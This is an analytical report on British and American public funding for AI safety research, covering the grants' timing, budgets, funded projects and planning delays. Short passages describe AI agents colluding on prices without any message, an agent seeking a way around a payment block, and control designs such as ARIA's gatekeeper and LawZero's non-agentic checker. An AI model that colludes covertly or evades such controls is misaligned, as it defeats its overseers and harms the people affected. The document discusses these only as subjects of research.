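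The philanthropies behind much of the field came under attack too. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed a "doomer industrial complex" for public hostility to the technology, and that another critic called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy told the magazine that AI had enormous potential but posed "some unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work to manage them. This reply answers the charge that Open Philanthropy is hostile to technology, but not the separate worry that a private donor can help to set a government's research priorities.

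These critics agreed that extinction received too much attention, but they would have spent the money in very different ways. AI Now wanted governments to restrain the companies, Sacks wanted fewer obstacles in their way, and the Lords committee wanted both more protection and faster growth.

On the day he published the statement, Hendrycks replied to the charge that it neglected present harms. He said it was crucial to address those harms, and he saw no reason why regulators could not manage them and the longer-term risks together. Governments can issue statements and pass laws on both, but doing both is harder with a fixed budget or a team of ten researchers, who can't run every test at once.

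Hogarth acknowledged this limit in his reply to the Lords. He denied ignoring the benefits of AI and called the choice "a sequencing challenge". The taskforce would deal first with risks to national security, because researchers at the leading companies had begun to warn about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Baroness Harding doubted that a team of AI researchers could understand the wider social effects. The advisory board's membership gave her doubt some support, because three of the seven members were national security officials and only one, a family doctor, was there to speak for everyday uses of AI.

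The taskforce did do some work on present harms. It brought in Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social effects of AI. It also listed societal harm as one of four subjects for its demonstrations at the summit, alongside misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The new institute's plans for testing models also covered bias, privacy and psychological effects.

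The criticism is fairly strong as a claim about attention, since Sunak quoted a sentence about extinction when he announced the institute, and the taskforce put national security first. It is much weaker as a claim about money. Ministers had promised the £100 million to infrastructure and procurement, never to people harmed by biased or unreliable software, so the new emphasis on safety mainly displaced a plan to build and buy more AI. When ministers offered money to outside researchers in 2024, their examples of the dangers to be studied, according to Computer Weekly, were deepfakes and cyberattacks, which were already doing harm.

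## AI summits and the UK institute's first grants

British ministers promised their first research grants for AI safety at a summit in May 2024, almost five months before anyone could apply for them. Summits encourage governments to announce grants before they are ready, because the dates are fixed and the host needs something to announce. A new law takes too long to write and an international agreement depends on other countries, but a minister can promise research money quickly because she needs only an amount, a subject and her colleagues' agreement.

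A funding call takes longer to prepare than an announcement because officials have to decide who may apply, how reviewers will score proposals, what terms the winners must accept and who will make the payments. They can do most of this after the minister has announced the funding at the summit, while researchers sign up for updates on a web page.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, led to a new institution but not to a call for proposals. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute six days before the summit opened, which he could do quickly because ministers only had to make the existing UK taskforce permanent. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* describes the institute's job as examining, evaluating and testing new types of AI. This work did not require a grants competition.

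Bletchley still helped make the later grants possible, because the technology department now had a permanent body with enough specialists to run a competition. The summit was also the first of a series, and Britain co-hosted the next one with South Korea just over six months later, so its ministers soon needed something else to announce.

### Seoul, May 2024

On 22 May 2024, the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* named Shahar Avin and Christopher Summerfield to lead the programme. Avin would join the institute on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Summerfield was already one of its research directors. UK Research and Innovation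 (UKRI) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, would help deliver the programme.

The announcement gave no deadline or maximum grant size. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), guidance published the same day, said officials expected to make about 20 exploratory grants and invite larger bids later, with application details to follow "in due course". The government therefore promised the funding before it opened the call, although the programme already had leaders, partners and an outline of its subject.

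Most of the summit's other results did not require a research budget. Computer Weekly reported from Seoul that sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments, and that ten countries and the European Union signed a statement on cooperation in AI safety science. The British grants gave ministers something more concrete to announce, at a fairly low cost.

On the same day, Sunak called a general election for 4 July. British governments avoid new spending announcements during an election campaign, so Donelan made her promise at almost the last possible moment. Without a summit that week, the programme would probably have had to wait for the next government, which might have changed or dropped it.

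### From the promise to the grants

Labour won the election, and the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, opened the competition on 15 October 2024. The UK government kept the total at £8.5 million but offered only £4 million in the first phase, enough for 20 grants at the maximum of £200,000. It said it would release the rest in later phases.

The AI Safety Institute's official notice, *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024), begins "Further to the AI Seoul Summit announcement". It also repeats a sentence from May saying that the institute would "shortly" invite proposals, although it was already inviting them. This links the call to the summit much more directly than anything in the SLES solicitation links that programme to ChatGPT. It is good evidence that officials were carrying out a promise, but not that the summit gave them the idea.

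Researchers had 42 days to apply, until 26 November, for grants lasting 12 months. They needed only an approximate budget at first, and the AI Safety Institute asked for details if a proposal reached the final panel. The institute let businesses, charities and government bodies compete alongside universities, whereas NSF had limited SLES to universities and non-profit research organisations. A British organisation had to lead each project, but could pass up to 30% of the money to partners abroad. Winners would own any intellectual property they created, but had to make reasonable efforts to share their findings and release any software as open source.

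The list of delivery partners had changed since May. The institute now named the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both part of UKRI, and no longer mentioned the Alan Turing Institute. A team from the Turing later won one of the grants. An organisation that helps run a competition normally should not enter it, which may explain the change, but the government does not seem to have given a reason.

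More than 300 organisations and teams applied, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82. A panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist, and the institute chose 20 winners, fewer than 7% of applications. The institute could easily have considered more projects if it had wanted to spend the whole £8.5 million at once.

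The institute had planned to confirm the winners by the end of January 2025 and start the grants on 5 February. It published the list under the new name it adopted on 14 February, so the public announcement came at least two weeks after the planned confirmation date.

### How the wording changed between May and October

The two governments gave different reasons for the programme but asked for much the same research.

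| | May 2024, under the Conservatives | October 2024, under Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Systemic AI safety fast grants | Systemic AI Safety Grants |
| Main reason | Making AI "safe across the whole of society" | Building public trust so that AI can spread and support growth |
| Dangers named | Deepfakes, misinformation, cyberattacks | The same, plus AI failing unexpectedly, for example in finance |
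| Economic benefits | Productivity, mentioned briefly | Growth, productivity and better public services, mentioned throughout |
| Period of concern | Before more advanced models arrive | The next two to five years |
| Money | Up to £8.5 million | £4 million at first, with the rest to follow |

The word "fast" disappeared after officials had spent the summer preparing the call. Kyle said his focus was "speeding up the adoption of AI across the country", and he presented safety research as a way to make people trust the technology. Labour's argument was close to the reason Donelan had given for the £100 million taskforce in April 2023.

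The research topics were more stable. Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* lists three examples from the original notice: trust in authentic digital media, protecting energy and healthcare systems from cyberattacks, and the side effects of AI systems that act on their own online. All three remained within the scope of the October call. Ian Hogarth also remained the institute's chair through the election. Most likely, the institute's staff had set the subject, and each government explained it in terms of its own priorities.

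### Why the first grants went to societal resilience

The institute had begun by testing models for dangerous abilities. It offered its first grants for studies of hospitals, workplaces, courts, online platforms and telephone networks, rather than for more tests of that kind.

Donelan said the institute now had ways to evaluate models, so the next phase should deal with society as a whole. The AI Security Institute explained more specifically how the two kinds of work fit together. A model evaluation can show that a chatbot is able to help someone attack a computer network, but not whether a particular hospital would withstand the attack, how long its staff could work on paper, or which patients would be at risk. Research on the hospital can answer those questions and lead to improvements that help the hospital whichever model the attacker uses.

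The institute also lacked much of the knowledge it needed. It could hire machine learning specialists, but would struggle to employ experts on every industry that might adopt AI. In its guidance, the institute said the competition should reach "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". A grant of £200,000 is enough for a small team to study one such problem for a year. It pays for much less research on the largest models, because that work needs a lot of computing power and often access that companies gave to the institute but not to most universities.

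There may also have been a political reason, since a programme on deepfakes and failing public services conveniently answered the complaint the House of Lords committee had made three months earlier. No minister seems to have described the programme as a response to that complaint.

The institute's choice of Avin to lead the programme suggests that it had not given up its original concerns. His centre at Cambridge, CSER, studies threats to human survival, while the programme covered more ordinary kinds of disruption. People who worry about extreme risks often support such work because a society that handles small failures well may be better prepared for large ones.

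The list of winners also suggests a less strict distinction between society and models than the call did. Six of the 20 project titles refer to AI agents. One Oxford project applies the philosophy of hard choices to how AI systems make decisions, which is quite close to alignment research. All but three of the projects involve a university, although the institute had tried to attract a wider range of applicants.

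### Two of the funded projects

In the PRIV-LOC project, Shoaib Ehsan of the University of Southampton, Jack Stilgoe of University College London and Michael Milford of Queensland University of Technology are studying whether AI can work out where someone took a photograph. Deleting the location data that a phone may store in an image file does not help if a model can identify the place from the road markings, plants, rooflines and rubbish bins. A stalker could then find a person's street from a picture of her garden. The project aims to measure this risk and find technical and social ways to reduce it. A technical remedy might be to make the model refuse such requests, and a social one might be for platforms to warn people before they post.

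At the University of Edinburgh, Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen are studying how AI agents behave in competitive and cooperative games. The institute wants to know whether competition or collusion can emerge without anyone designing it.

A pricing game shows how this could happen. Suppose two shops let AI agents set their prices each day. If both charge a high price, each shop earns £10. If one undercuts the other, it earns £15 and its rival earns £2. If both charge a low price, each earns £5. On a single day, a low price always earns more. Over many days, an agent may learn that undercutting leads its rival to charge low prices from then on. Let δ be the weight each agent gives to tomorrow's profit compared with today's. Keeping prices high forever is worth 10/(1 − δ), while undercutting once and then earning £5 a day is worth 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Keeping prices high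 is at least as profitable whenever δ is one half or more. The two agents could therefore keep prices high without exchanging a message, and an inspector who read their instructions would find nothing about collusion.

This example shows the general problem, not the Edinburgh team's method. Real agents built on language models may be less consistent than the ones in the example, or may cooperate for other reasons, such as imitating human behaviour in their training data. Experiments are useful because theory alone cannot show which will happen.

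The 12-month grants were due to finish in early 2026. Individual teams may have released their own papers, but the institute does not seem to have published a collected account of the results, so the programme's findings are harder to judge for now than its choice of projects.

### What happened to the rest of the £8.5 million

The first phase could have cost at most £4 million, which left £4.5 million of the sum Donelan had promised. The AI Safety Institute told applicants that it planned "more substantial awards" in future rounds, and that one of the main tests of the first phase would be whether it identified good subjects for larger grants in the second.

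There is no sign that the second phase took place. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the application window as closed and lists no further round. Nobody seems to have announced that the programme had ended or said what became of the remaining money. The institute may have spent some of it on a later scheme, cut it, or kept it for future use. The promise was for "up to" £8.5 million, so ministers did not strictly break it by spending less.

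The best guess is that the money, or at least the staff time, went to the Challenge Fund, which the institute opened on 5 March 2025, soon after it chose the Systemic winners. The new fund had the same maximum grant, and resilience was one of its subjects. Departmental accounts that separated the two schemes would settle the question.

### The institute's later calls

The institute's later calls covered a wide range of safety research, although its new name suggested more interest in deliberate threats such as cyberattacks. According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, the fund had four priorities: safeguards against misuse, ways to control AI systems, alignment with human intentions, and the resilience of infrastructure. The minister for AI, Feryal Clark, again linked safety to growth, saying that systems had to be secure and trusted before Britain could benefit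 fully from them.

The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and was open to researchers in other countries. The institute took more control of the process than it had with the Systemic grants, for which UKRI's research councils had organised the review. A member of the institute's staff now helped each shortlisted team improve its proposal. This probably produced projects that were more useful to the institute, but it also gave the funder more influence over what researchers proposed and may have favoured people who already shared its view of the field.

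The Alignment Project was much larger. The AI Security Institute opened it on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The call covered two problems with AI systems that might act against people's interests. One was how to stop a system from carrying out a dangerous action it attempts, and the other was how to design systems that do not attempt one. For instance, a bank that lets an AI agent handle payments could have separate software block any suspicious transfer. That would address only the first problem, because the agent might still look for a way around the block.

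| Scheme | Opened | Money | Connection with a summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 15 October 2024 | £4 million first phase, from a promised £8.5 million | Ministers promised the money at Seoul |
| Challenge Fund | 5 March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 for each project | None apparent |
| Alignment Project | 30 July 2025 | Over £15 million, later £27 million | Ministers announced the awards and extra money as a summit in India ended |

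Neither the Challenge Fund nor the Alignment Project had an opening date tied to a summit. By then the institute had staff who knew how to run a funding competition, and it did not need a summit to start one. A summit may therefore matter more for a government's first call than for later ones.

### The Alignment Project's awards

The institute planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025 (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, 2025). Ministers announced the winners in February 2026, as the AI Impact Summit in India was ending. Applicants may have heard earlier, and the institute also needed time to bring in new funders. But the date fits the Seoul pattern of ministers using a summit to publicise work that had begun months before.

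The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average grant was £450,000, more than twice the largest Systemic grant.

One of the winners was LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. It is developing Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, because a system without goals of its own should be less likely to deceive people. The system also tracks the sources of its information to help it separate facts from opinions.

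At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. An ordinary optimiser behaves a little like a ball that rolls downhill and stops in whichever hollow it reaches. Different hollows correspond to different models, and it is hard to predict where the ball will stop. Silverstein and a colleague designed a method that behaves more like a ball rolling without friction, which lets them calculate how likely it is to be in each region. The project will test whether this can help steer training towards safer models. For that to work, researchers would also need to be able to tell which regions contain the safe models.

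The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. Their work includes the question of what a system should remember, since designers can make it forget things, which an employer cannot do with an employee.

Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. The AI Security Institute says the board guides the fund's direction and research focus, while outside reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals. Bengio may have had no part in the decision on LawZero, but the institute does not seem to have explained how it dealt with his overlapping roles.

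### Companies as funders

Much of the extra money came from the AI industry, which the research is meant to make safer. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million, a proportion close to Open Philanthropy's share of SLES. Microsoft joined at the same time, and Amazon Web Services and Anthropic had supported the fund since its launch, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

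This raises the same worry about a funder's commercial interests as Amazon's partnership with NSF. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its money would only let the institute fund more projects, not influence how it chose them. The dates partly support this, because OpenAI joined after the institute had written the questions and received the applications. Anthropic and Amazon were involved from the start, so the dates are less reassuring about them, though there is no evidence that either company shaped the call.

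In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gave the same date. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", but expects to offer other academic grants. Ministers had promised further rounds at both the Seoul and Indian summits, and neither had opened by late 2026. A weakness of summit promises is that ministers get most of the publicity when they announce a programme, and few journalists return two years later to ask about its second phase.

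### The 2026 Budget

The institute's largest recent funding increase came from a national budget. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out a government package to spread the benefits of AI and protect the country from its dangers. The package included another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in his Budget four days later.

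The newspaper linked the money to security incidents earlier in the year involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also mentioned that governments and companies had shut down websites on 22 October, after AI models found serious flaws in the programming language PHP. The PHP flaws are very unlikely to have caused the increase, since ministers published the package only two days later and a Budget takes months to prepare. The earlier incidents had more time to influence it. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) quotes the government's more general reason, that the risks grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used.

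Ministers have not said how much of the £120 million will go to outside researchers. The institute also tests models and employs a large technical staff, so the sum should not count as grant money until the institute issues a call. The Budget included a separate £25 million challenge fund for AI and cybersecurity, but its stated purpose is to support British innovation, so it probably does not qualify as a dedicated call on AI safety.

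### Was the money new?

Critics of summit promises often say that governments are relabelling money they already planned to spend. This was largely true at Bletchley, since the institute inherited the taskforce's £100 million.

On the first day of the Seoul summit, the UK government also named the finalists for the Manchester Prize, which was unrelated to safety grants. The finalists were newly announced, but the £1 million they would share came from a prize the government had created in March 2023, more than a year before the summit.

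Ministers did not say whether the £8.5 million was new money from the Treasury or would come from the institute's existing budget. The existing budget seems more likely, because the institute ran the scheme and had far more money than its early staff costs required. Repeated announcements also made the programme look bigger than it was. The £8.5 million announced in May, the £4 million announced in October and the £4 million in awards add up to £16.5 million, but the 20 grants cost at most £4 million.

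The objection is weaker for the later money. OpenAI's £5.6 million could not have been relabelled government spending. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, describes the Budget's funding for AI security as new and its funding for quantum computing as repackaged. techUK had lobbied for more money for the institute, so it had a reason to welcome the increase, but its judgement is more credible because it called other parts of the Budget repackaged.

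Even if the £8.5 million had already been budgeted and the Seoul summit didn't increase total spending, the summit could still have triggered the call. The institute could have spent the same sum on salaries, computing or more tests of models, leaving outside researchers with nothing to apply for. There is good evidence that the summit determined when the institute promised the grants, but much less that it determined their subject, and the institute might well have opened a similar competition later without it. A business plan from early 2024 that already included a grants programme would show that the summit mainly affected the timing.

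### Canada, which did not host

Canada's government funded AI safety without hosting one of these summits. In April 2024, about six weeks before the Seoul summit, it promised C$50 million for a Canadian AI Safety Institute in its plans for that year's federal budget. It opened the institute in November. A budget has some of the same effects as a summit because it also has a fixed date and ministers want new things to announce.

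Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, contributed a statement to Britain's announcement in Seoul. He mentioned his country's AI strategy, its proposed AI law and its part in founding an international partnership on AI, but promised no research grants. Canada's institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, later joined the British institute as founding supporters of the Alignment Project.

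A government therefore did not need to host a summit to fund work on AI safety. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of summits in general, because Canada took part in them and signed the declaration at Seoul. Its ministers may have felt some of the same pressure to have their own institute once Britain and the United States had theirs.

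## Why years pass between a trigger and a grant

The planning lag is the time between an event that makes a funder want to act and the first grant that results. Donelan promised £8.5 million at Seoul, but the institute planned to start its first grants more than eight months later. NSF took about twenty months from the first talks on SLES to the first awards. Anyone looking for a call's trigger has to allow for this lag.

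### The stages of the lag

One can write the lag as a sum:

lag = decision + budget + text of the call + application window + review + award + start of work

The decision stage ends when someone with enough authority agrees that the agency should fund the subject. The start of work is a separate stage because universities may still have to hire people after the award. Stages can overlap, since officials often draft a call while they are looking for the money, so adding the stages' lengths gives the correct total time only if each is measured from the end of the one before.

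Agencies publish time targets mainly for the review stage. NSF's six-month target runs from the proposal deadline to the division director's decision, so it excludes the time spent designing the call beforehand and the financial checks afterward.

NSF's six-month target for processing proposals also allows for exceptions. NSF (2013) reported that it had processed 78% of proposals within six months in the 2012 fiscal year, against a goal of 70%. The goal is now 75%, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a 2026 newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, so NSF can meet it even if a quarter of applicants wait longer. FASEB also reports that NSF has difficulty recruiting reviewers for small research communities and for rapidly developing technologies, and AI safety in 2023 was both. In a small field, many of the people able to judge a proposal have worked with the applicant.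 NSF plans to start its reforms with the rules on such conflicts of interest.

When DSIT, the British technology department, announced the Challenge Fund in 2025, it said it would name the successful projects within 12 weeks. But the AI Security Institute told applicants that it might need 12 weeks just to shortlist their expressions of interest, with a second stage to follow. A researcher who relied on DSIT's announcement could have expected the money months too early.

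### The two budget calendars

American agencies start planning a budget about a year and a half before the money becomes available. The 2023 fiscal year began on 1 October 2022, so NSF would have started drafting its request for that year in 2021, before the first talks on SLES. It worked so far ahead that it still marked the 2022 figures "TBD" in the request's table of research awards.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months into the 2023 fiscal year, when NSF's budget request for 2024 was close to final. NSF (2023) published that request in March and based its forecast of proposals partly on "planned competitions", so it must have known roughly which competitions it would run. The first request NSF could draft from the beginning with ChatGPT in mind was for the 2025 fiscal year, which began in October 2024.

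An agency has more freedom within its budget than these dates suggest. Congress gives NSF large sums for research and mostly lets the agency choose which programmes to fund. NSF's own share of SLES was about $7.5 million a year, which it could have covered by making slightly fewer awards in other programmes.

The budget calendar may also help explain why the SLES call appeared in February. President Biden signed the 2023 budget into law on 29 December 2022, 60 days before NSF published the solicitation, and an agency would want to know its budget before inviting proposals. NSF planned to spend the first $10 million in that fiscal year. The first proposals were due on 26 May, 127 days before the fiscal year ended on 30 September, which is less than the six months NSF normally allows for decisions. NSF can carry some money into the next year, so the September date was not a strict limit. Still,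 the calendar gave an agency with a finished draft a good reason to publish it that February, regardless of ChatGPT.

Britain sets its budgets less often. The spending review of October 2021 fixed research budgets for the three financial years from April 2022 to March 2025, so an official who became worried about AI in December 2022 was nine months into a three-year plan. But the chancellor can add money at any Budget, and a government with a majority rarely loses a vote on spending. British ministers can therefore move faster than American officials if the Treasury agrees, as they did when they found £100 million for the UK taskforce partway through the plan.

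The end of that period may have affected the institute's first grants. It opened its call on 15 October 2024, two weeks before the Budget that set departments' spending for the following year, so it may not have known how much it could spend after March 2025. That would explain why it at first offered less than half of the promised £8.5 million, though the government does not seem to have given this reason.

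### What an official could still change in December 2022

Suppose an official at NSF and another in a British ministry read about ChatGPT in mid-December 2022 and decided that their governments should fund AI safety research. The table shows what each could still have changed.

| What the official might want | At NSF | In a British ministry |
|---|---|---|
| A larger regular budget | October 2024, in the first request drafted after ChatGPT | April 2025, after the three-year plan ended |
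| Money from another programme | Possible within months, if that programme could spare it | Possible within months, on the same condition |
| Extra money outside the cycle | A private gift, or an addition by Congress | An agreement with the Treasury, perhaps at the next Budget |
| A different text for a call | Easy for a call still in draft, such as SLES | No safety call seems to have been in draft |
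| Different winners in an open competition | Only by choosing differently among proposals already received | The same |
| A new explanation of existing work | Possible within days | Possible within days |

The official at NSF could have changed the wording and timing of SLES much more easily than whether it existed at all. A new programme would have taken longer, even with money from elsewhere in the agency. As a rough guide, the British institute later opened its call 146 days after promising the grants. At that pace, a programme thought of on 15 December 2022 would have opened in May 2023. If it then gave applicants as long as SLES did, and NSF took as long to announce the winners, the first awards would have come in January 2024.

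NSF opened SLES only 74 days after 15 December, a period that included the Christmas holidays. An unusually determined official might conceivably have designed a programme in that time, but would also have had to reach an agreement with two outside donors.

### How long each stage took

The next table applies the sum to the two calls. It combines the first three stages, because neither government has published separate dates for them.

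| Stage | SLES, first round | UK grants, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, budget and text | About 365 days of negotiation | 146 days from pledge to opening |
| Application window | 88 days | 42 days |
| Review and award | 158 days, to the public notice | 66 days, as planned |
| Start of work | About 31 days, for one project | 5 days, as planned |
| **Total** | **About 642 days, or 21 months** | **259 days, or eight and a half months** |
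| Length of projects | Up to three or four years | 12 months |

NSF may have committed some of the money before its notice of 31 October 2023, since it had planned to use funds from a fiscal year that ended a month earlier. The review itself could therefore have taken less than 158 days.

The British column uses the institute's planned dates for the last two stages. The deadline for proposals fell 188 days after the pledge. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* dates the name change to 14 February 2025. The public list of winners came out between then and 9 May, 268 to 352 days after the pledge.

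In both countries, the slowest part came before researchers could apply, taking about 57% of the total time for SLES and 56% for the British grants. Even if the negotiation that Hendrycks described as a "year" took only ten months, it was still longer than all the later stages put together. The British delay included an election campaign, but the 103 days from polling day to the opening of applications were still longer than either of the next two stages.

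Faster peer review would have made only a modest difference here, although review gets much of the blame for slow grants. If NSF had halved the time between the deadline and the award notice, the total would have fallen by 79 days, or about 12%, while halving the negotiation time would have saved about six months.

Britain's AI Safety Institute reviewed applications quickly while still using outside reviewers. It planned to tell applicants by mid-December, about three weeks after the deadline, whether they had been shortlisted. Shortlisted teams had until 9 January to send detailed budgets and partner information, and the panel and the institute had the rest of January to decide. The institute could move this quickly partly because it had so many reviewers.

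The two totals start at different points, so they do not show that Britain was more than twice as fast. The SLES figure includes private talks, while the British one starts with a public promise that officials must have discussed beforehand. If their planning began at the Bletchley summit, which is only a guess, the British total would be 461 days. A fairer comparison is the time from opening the call to starting work, which was about 277 days for SLES and a planned 113 for the British grants.

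### Ways round the lag

A philanthropy can approve a grant in any month, so a gift can save an agency from waiting for the next budget. But the gift may lengthen the decision stage, as it probably did for SLES, and it gives a private donor some influence over public research.

New money from the Treasury can be much larger and doesn't have to wait for the next spending review. But a minister has to want it enough to ask for it, and may want it for something other than research. For example, ministers announced £100 million for the UK taskforce less than five months after ChatGPT's release, but the money was for infrastructure and procurement. Researchers outside government had to wait another 540 days for the institute's first funding call.

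Governments can also announce awards that were already planned, as the United States did with its $140 million for AI institutes in May 2023. This is quick and costs nothing extra, but it produces no new research. It can also persuade the public and legislators that the government has responded to a problem, and so reduce the pressure for a funding call that would do more.

The last method is to give the decision to someone who already has a budget. This shortens the three stages that took longest in both SLES and the British grants.

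### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) appoints programme directors, who choose a problem, publish a thesis about it and invite teams to work on it. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, directed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis appeared in early 2024 and the programme was under way by the middle of that year. ARIA got from thesis to programme in only a few months partly because Parliament had already created the agency and the government had already given it money.

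When ARIA first described *Safeguarded AI*, it criticised existing ways of reducing AI risk as unreliable and called for quantitative safety guarantees, so the programme was clearly a dedicated call. It also began before the institute opened its competition in October 2024. ARIA therefore has the better claim to Britain's first dedicated call, although the institute's was the first from the body that ministers had created for AI safety.

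The programme's central idea was a "gatekeeper". Suppose an electricity company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on its grid. Engineers first build a mathematical model of the grid and state the risk they will accept, for example that the system's plan must not raise the probability of a blackout by more than a small amount ε compared with doing nothing:

P(blackout | AI's plan) − P(blackout | no action) ≤ ε

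The AI system then has to supply a plan and a proof that the plan meets this limit. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the gatekeeper blocks any plan that fails. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people don't have to trust the system that produced it, but they do have to trust the model of the grid. If the engineers forgot that a storm can bring down two power lines at once, a plan with a correct proof may still be dangerous.

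ARIA issued separate calls for the mathematical tools, the machine learning, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. By April 2025, it had chosen nine teams to work on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that Oxford researchers were leading two of them.

ARIA planned to give all £18 million for the machine-learning part, almost a third of the programme's funding, to a single non-profit. ARIA would first pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a listing for grant-seekers, dates the call for the second phase to 27 June 2025. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed.

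In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he had expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon acquire many of the abilities that the £18 million was supposed to develop. He told two colleagues that he would probably reject every team. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the idea on a call. Dalrymple admitted that he had not previously considered that he could abandon the selection so late.

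ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. By May 2026, Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, was its director. She said another reason for changing course was that countries had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI. The programme would instead use AI to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

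The current call from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its most important security properties. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA accepts applications at any time and reviews them every quarter, so applicants don't have to wait for it to design a new call, though it may make no awards in a given quarter and can close the call early.

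ARIA's flexibility was hard on applicants. Up to five teams had spent more than three months preparing for a competition that then had no winner. ARIA had paid for that preparation, but other organisations may have written proposals for the second phase at their own expense. The approach also depends heavily on the judgement of a few people. The only detailed account of the decision comes from the agency, so it is hard to tell whether an outside panel would have agreed. I think stopping was reasonable if Dalrymple really expected to reject every team, because otherwise the applicants would have had to finish before being turned down.

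### The case for slow grants

An open competition lets every qualified researcher apply, and it helps the funding agency explain why a particular group received public money. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, faced that question in late 2023. President Biden's executive order of 30 October had led to a new AI Safety Institute at NIST, and the agency was considering how to fund research outside government.

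On 14 December, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. The signatories were the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and both parties' leaders on two subcommittees, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They praised the agency's work on trustworthy AI but worried that the institute might fund outside organisations whose research was not transparent, as Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported. They wanted NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

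A press report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, connected the complaint with RAND, a think tank that had taken money from Open Philanthropy. NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process". Open Philanthropy had also helped to pay for SLES, but NSF had held an open competition. NIST did not yet have a competitive process when the lawmakers complained, within 45 days of the executive order. An agency that skips a competition to save a few months may lose that time answering Congress.

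The letter is good evidence that legislators expect fairness and openness, but not that slower review chooses better research. The legislators did not object to speed itself, and the British institute's timetable suggests that a competition can be both open and fairly quick.

Long grants are easier to justify than long delays. A doctorate in computer science takes about five years in the United States, so a professor can't responsibly take on a student with only one year of funding. Nor can a professor responsibly hire an engineer away from a well-paid job on those terms. NSF's three- and four-year projects could support a student for most of a doctorate. The British institute's 12-month grants suited teams that already had staff, but those teams had to start looking for more money almost at once.

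### The case for faster grants

Researchers wrote the first SLES proposals by 26 May 2023, ten weeks after GPT-4's release. A four-year project from that round would run until late 2027. Developers have since replaced their leading models many times, and researchers planning experiments in spring 2023 had nothing like the newer ones to study. In one test Ammann cites, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help, which would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

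How much the delay matters depends on the project. A survey of the mistakes chatbots made in 2023 would have been out of date within about a year, but a proof that a simple backup controller can stop a robot from falling remains valid whichever neural network the robot uses. Most of the first SLES awards were more like the proof, so the emphasis on control and verification that critics disliked probably kept the programme relevant for longer. Its two projects on generative AI were more likely to become outdated. Academics can usually change their methods during a grant, but they have less freedom to change the question.

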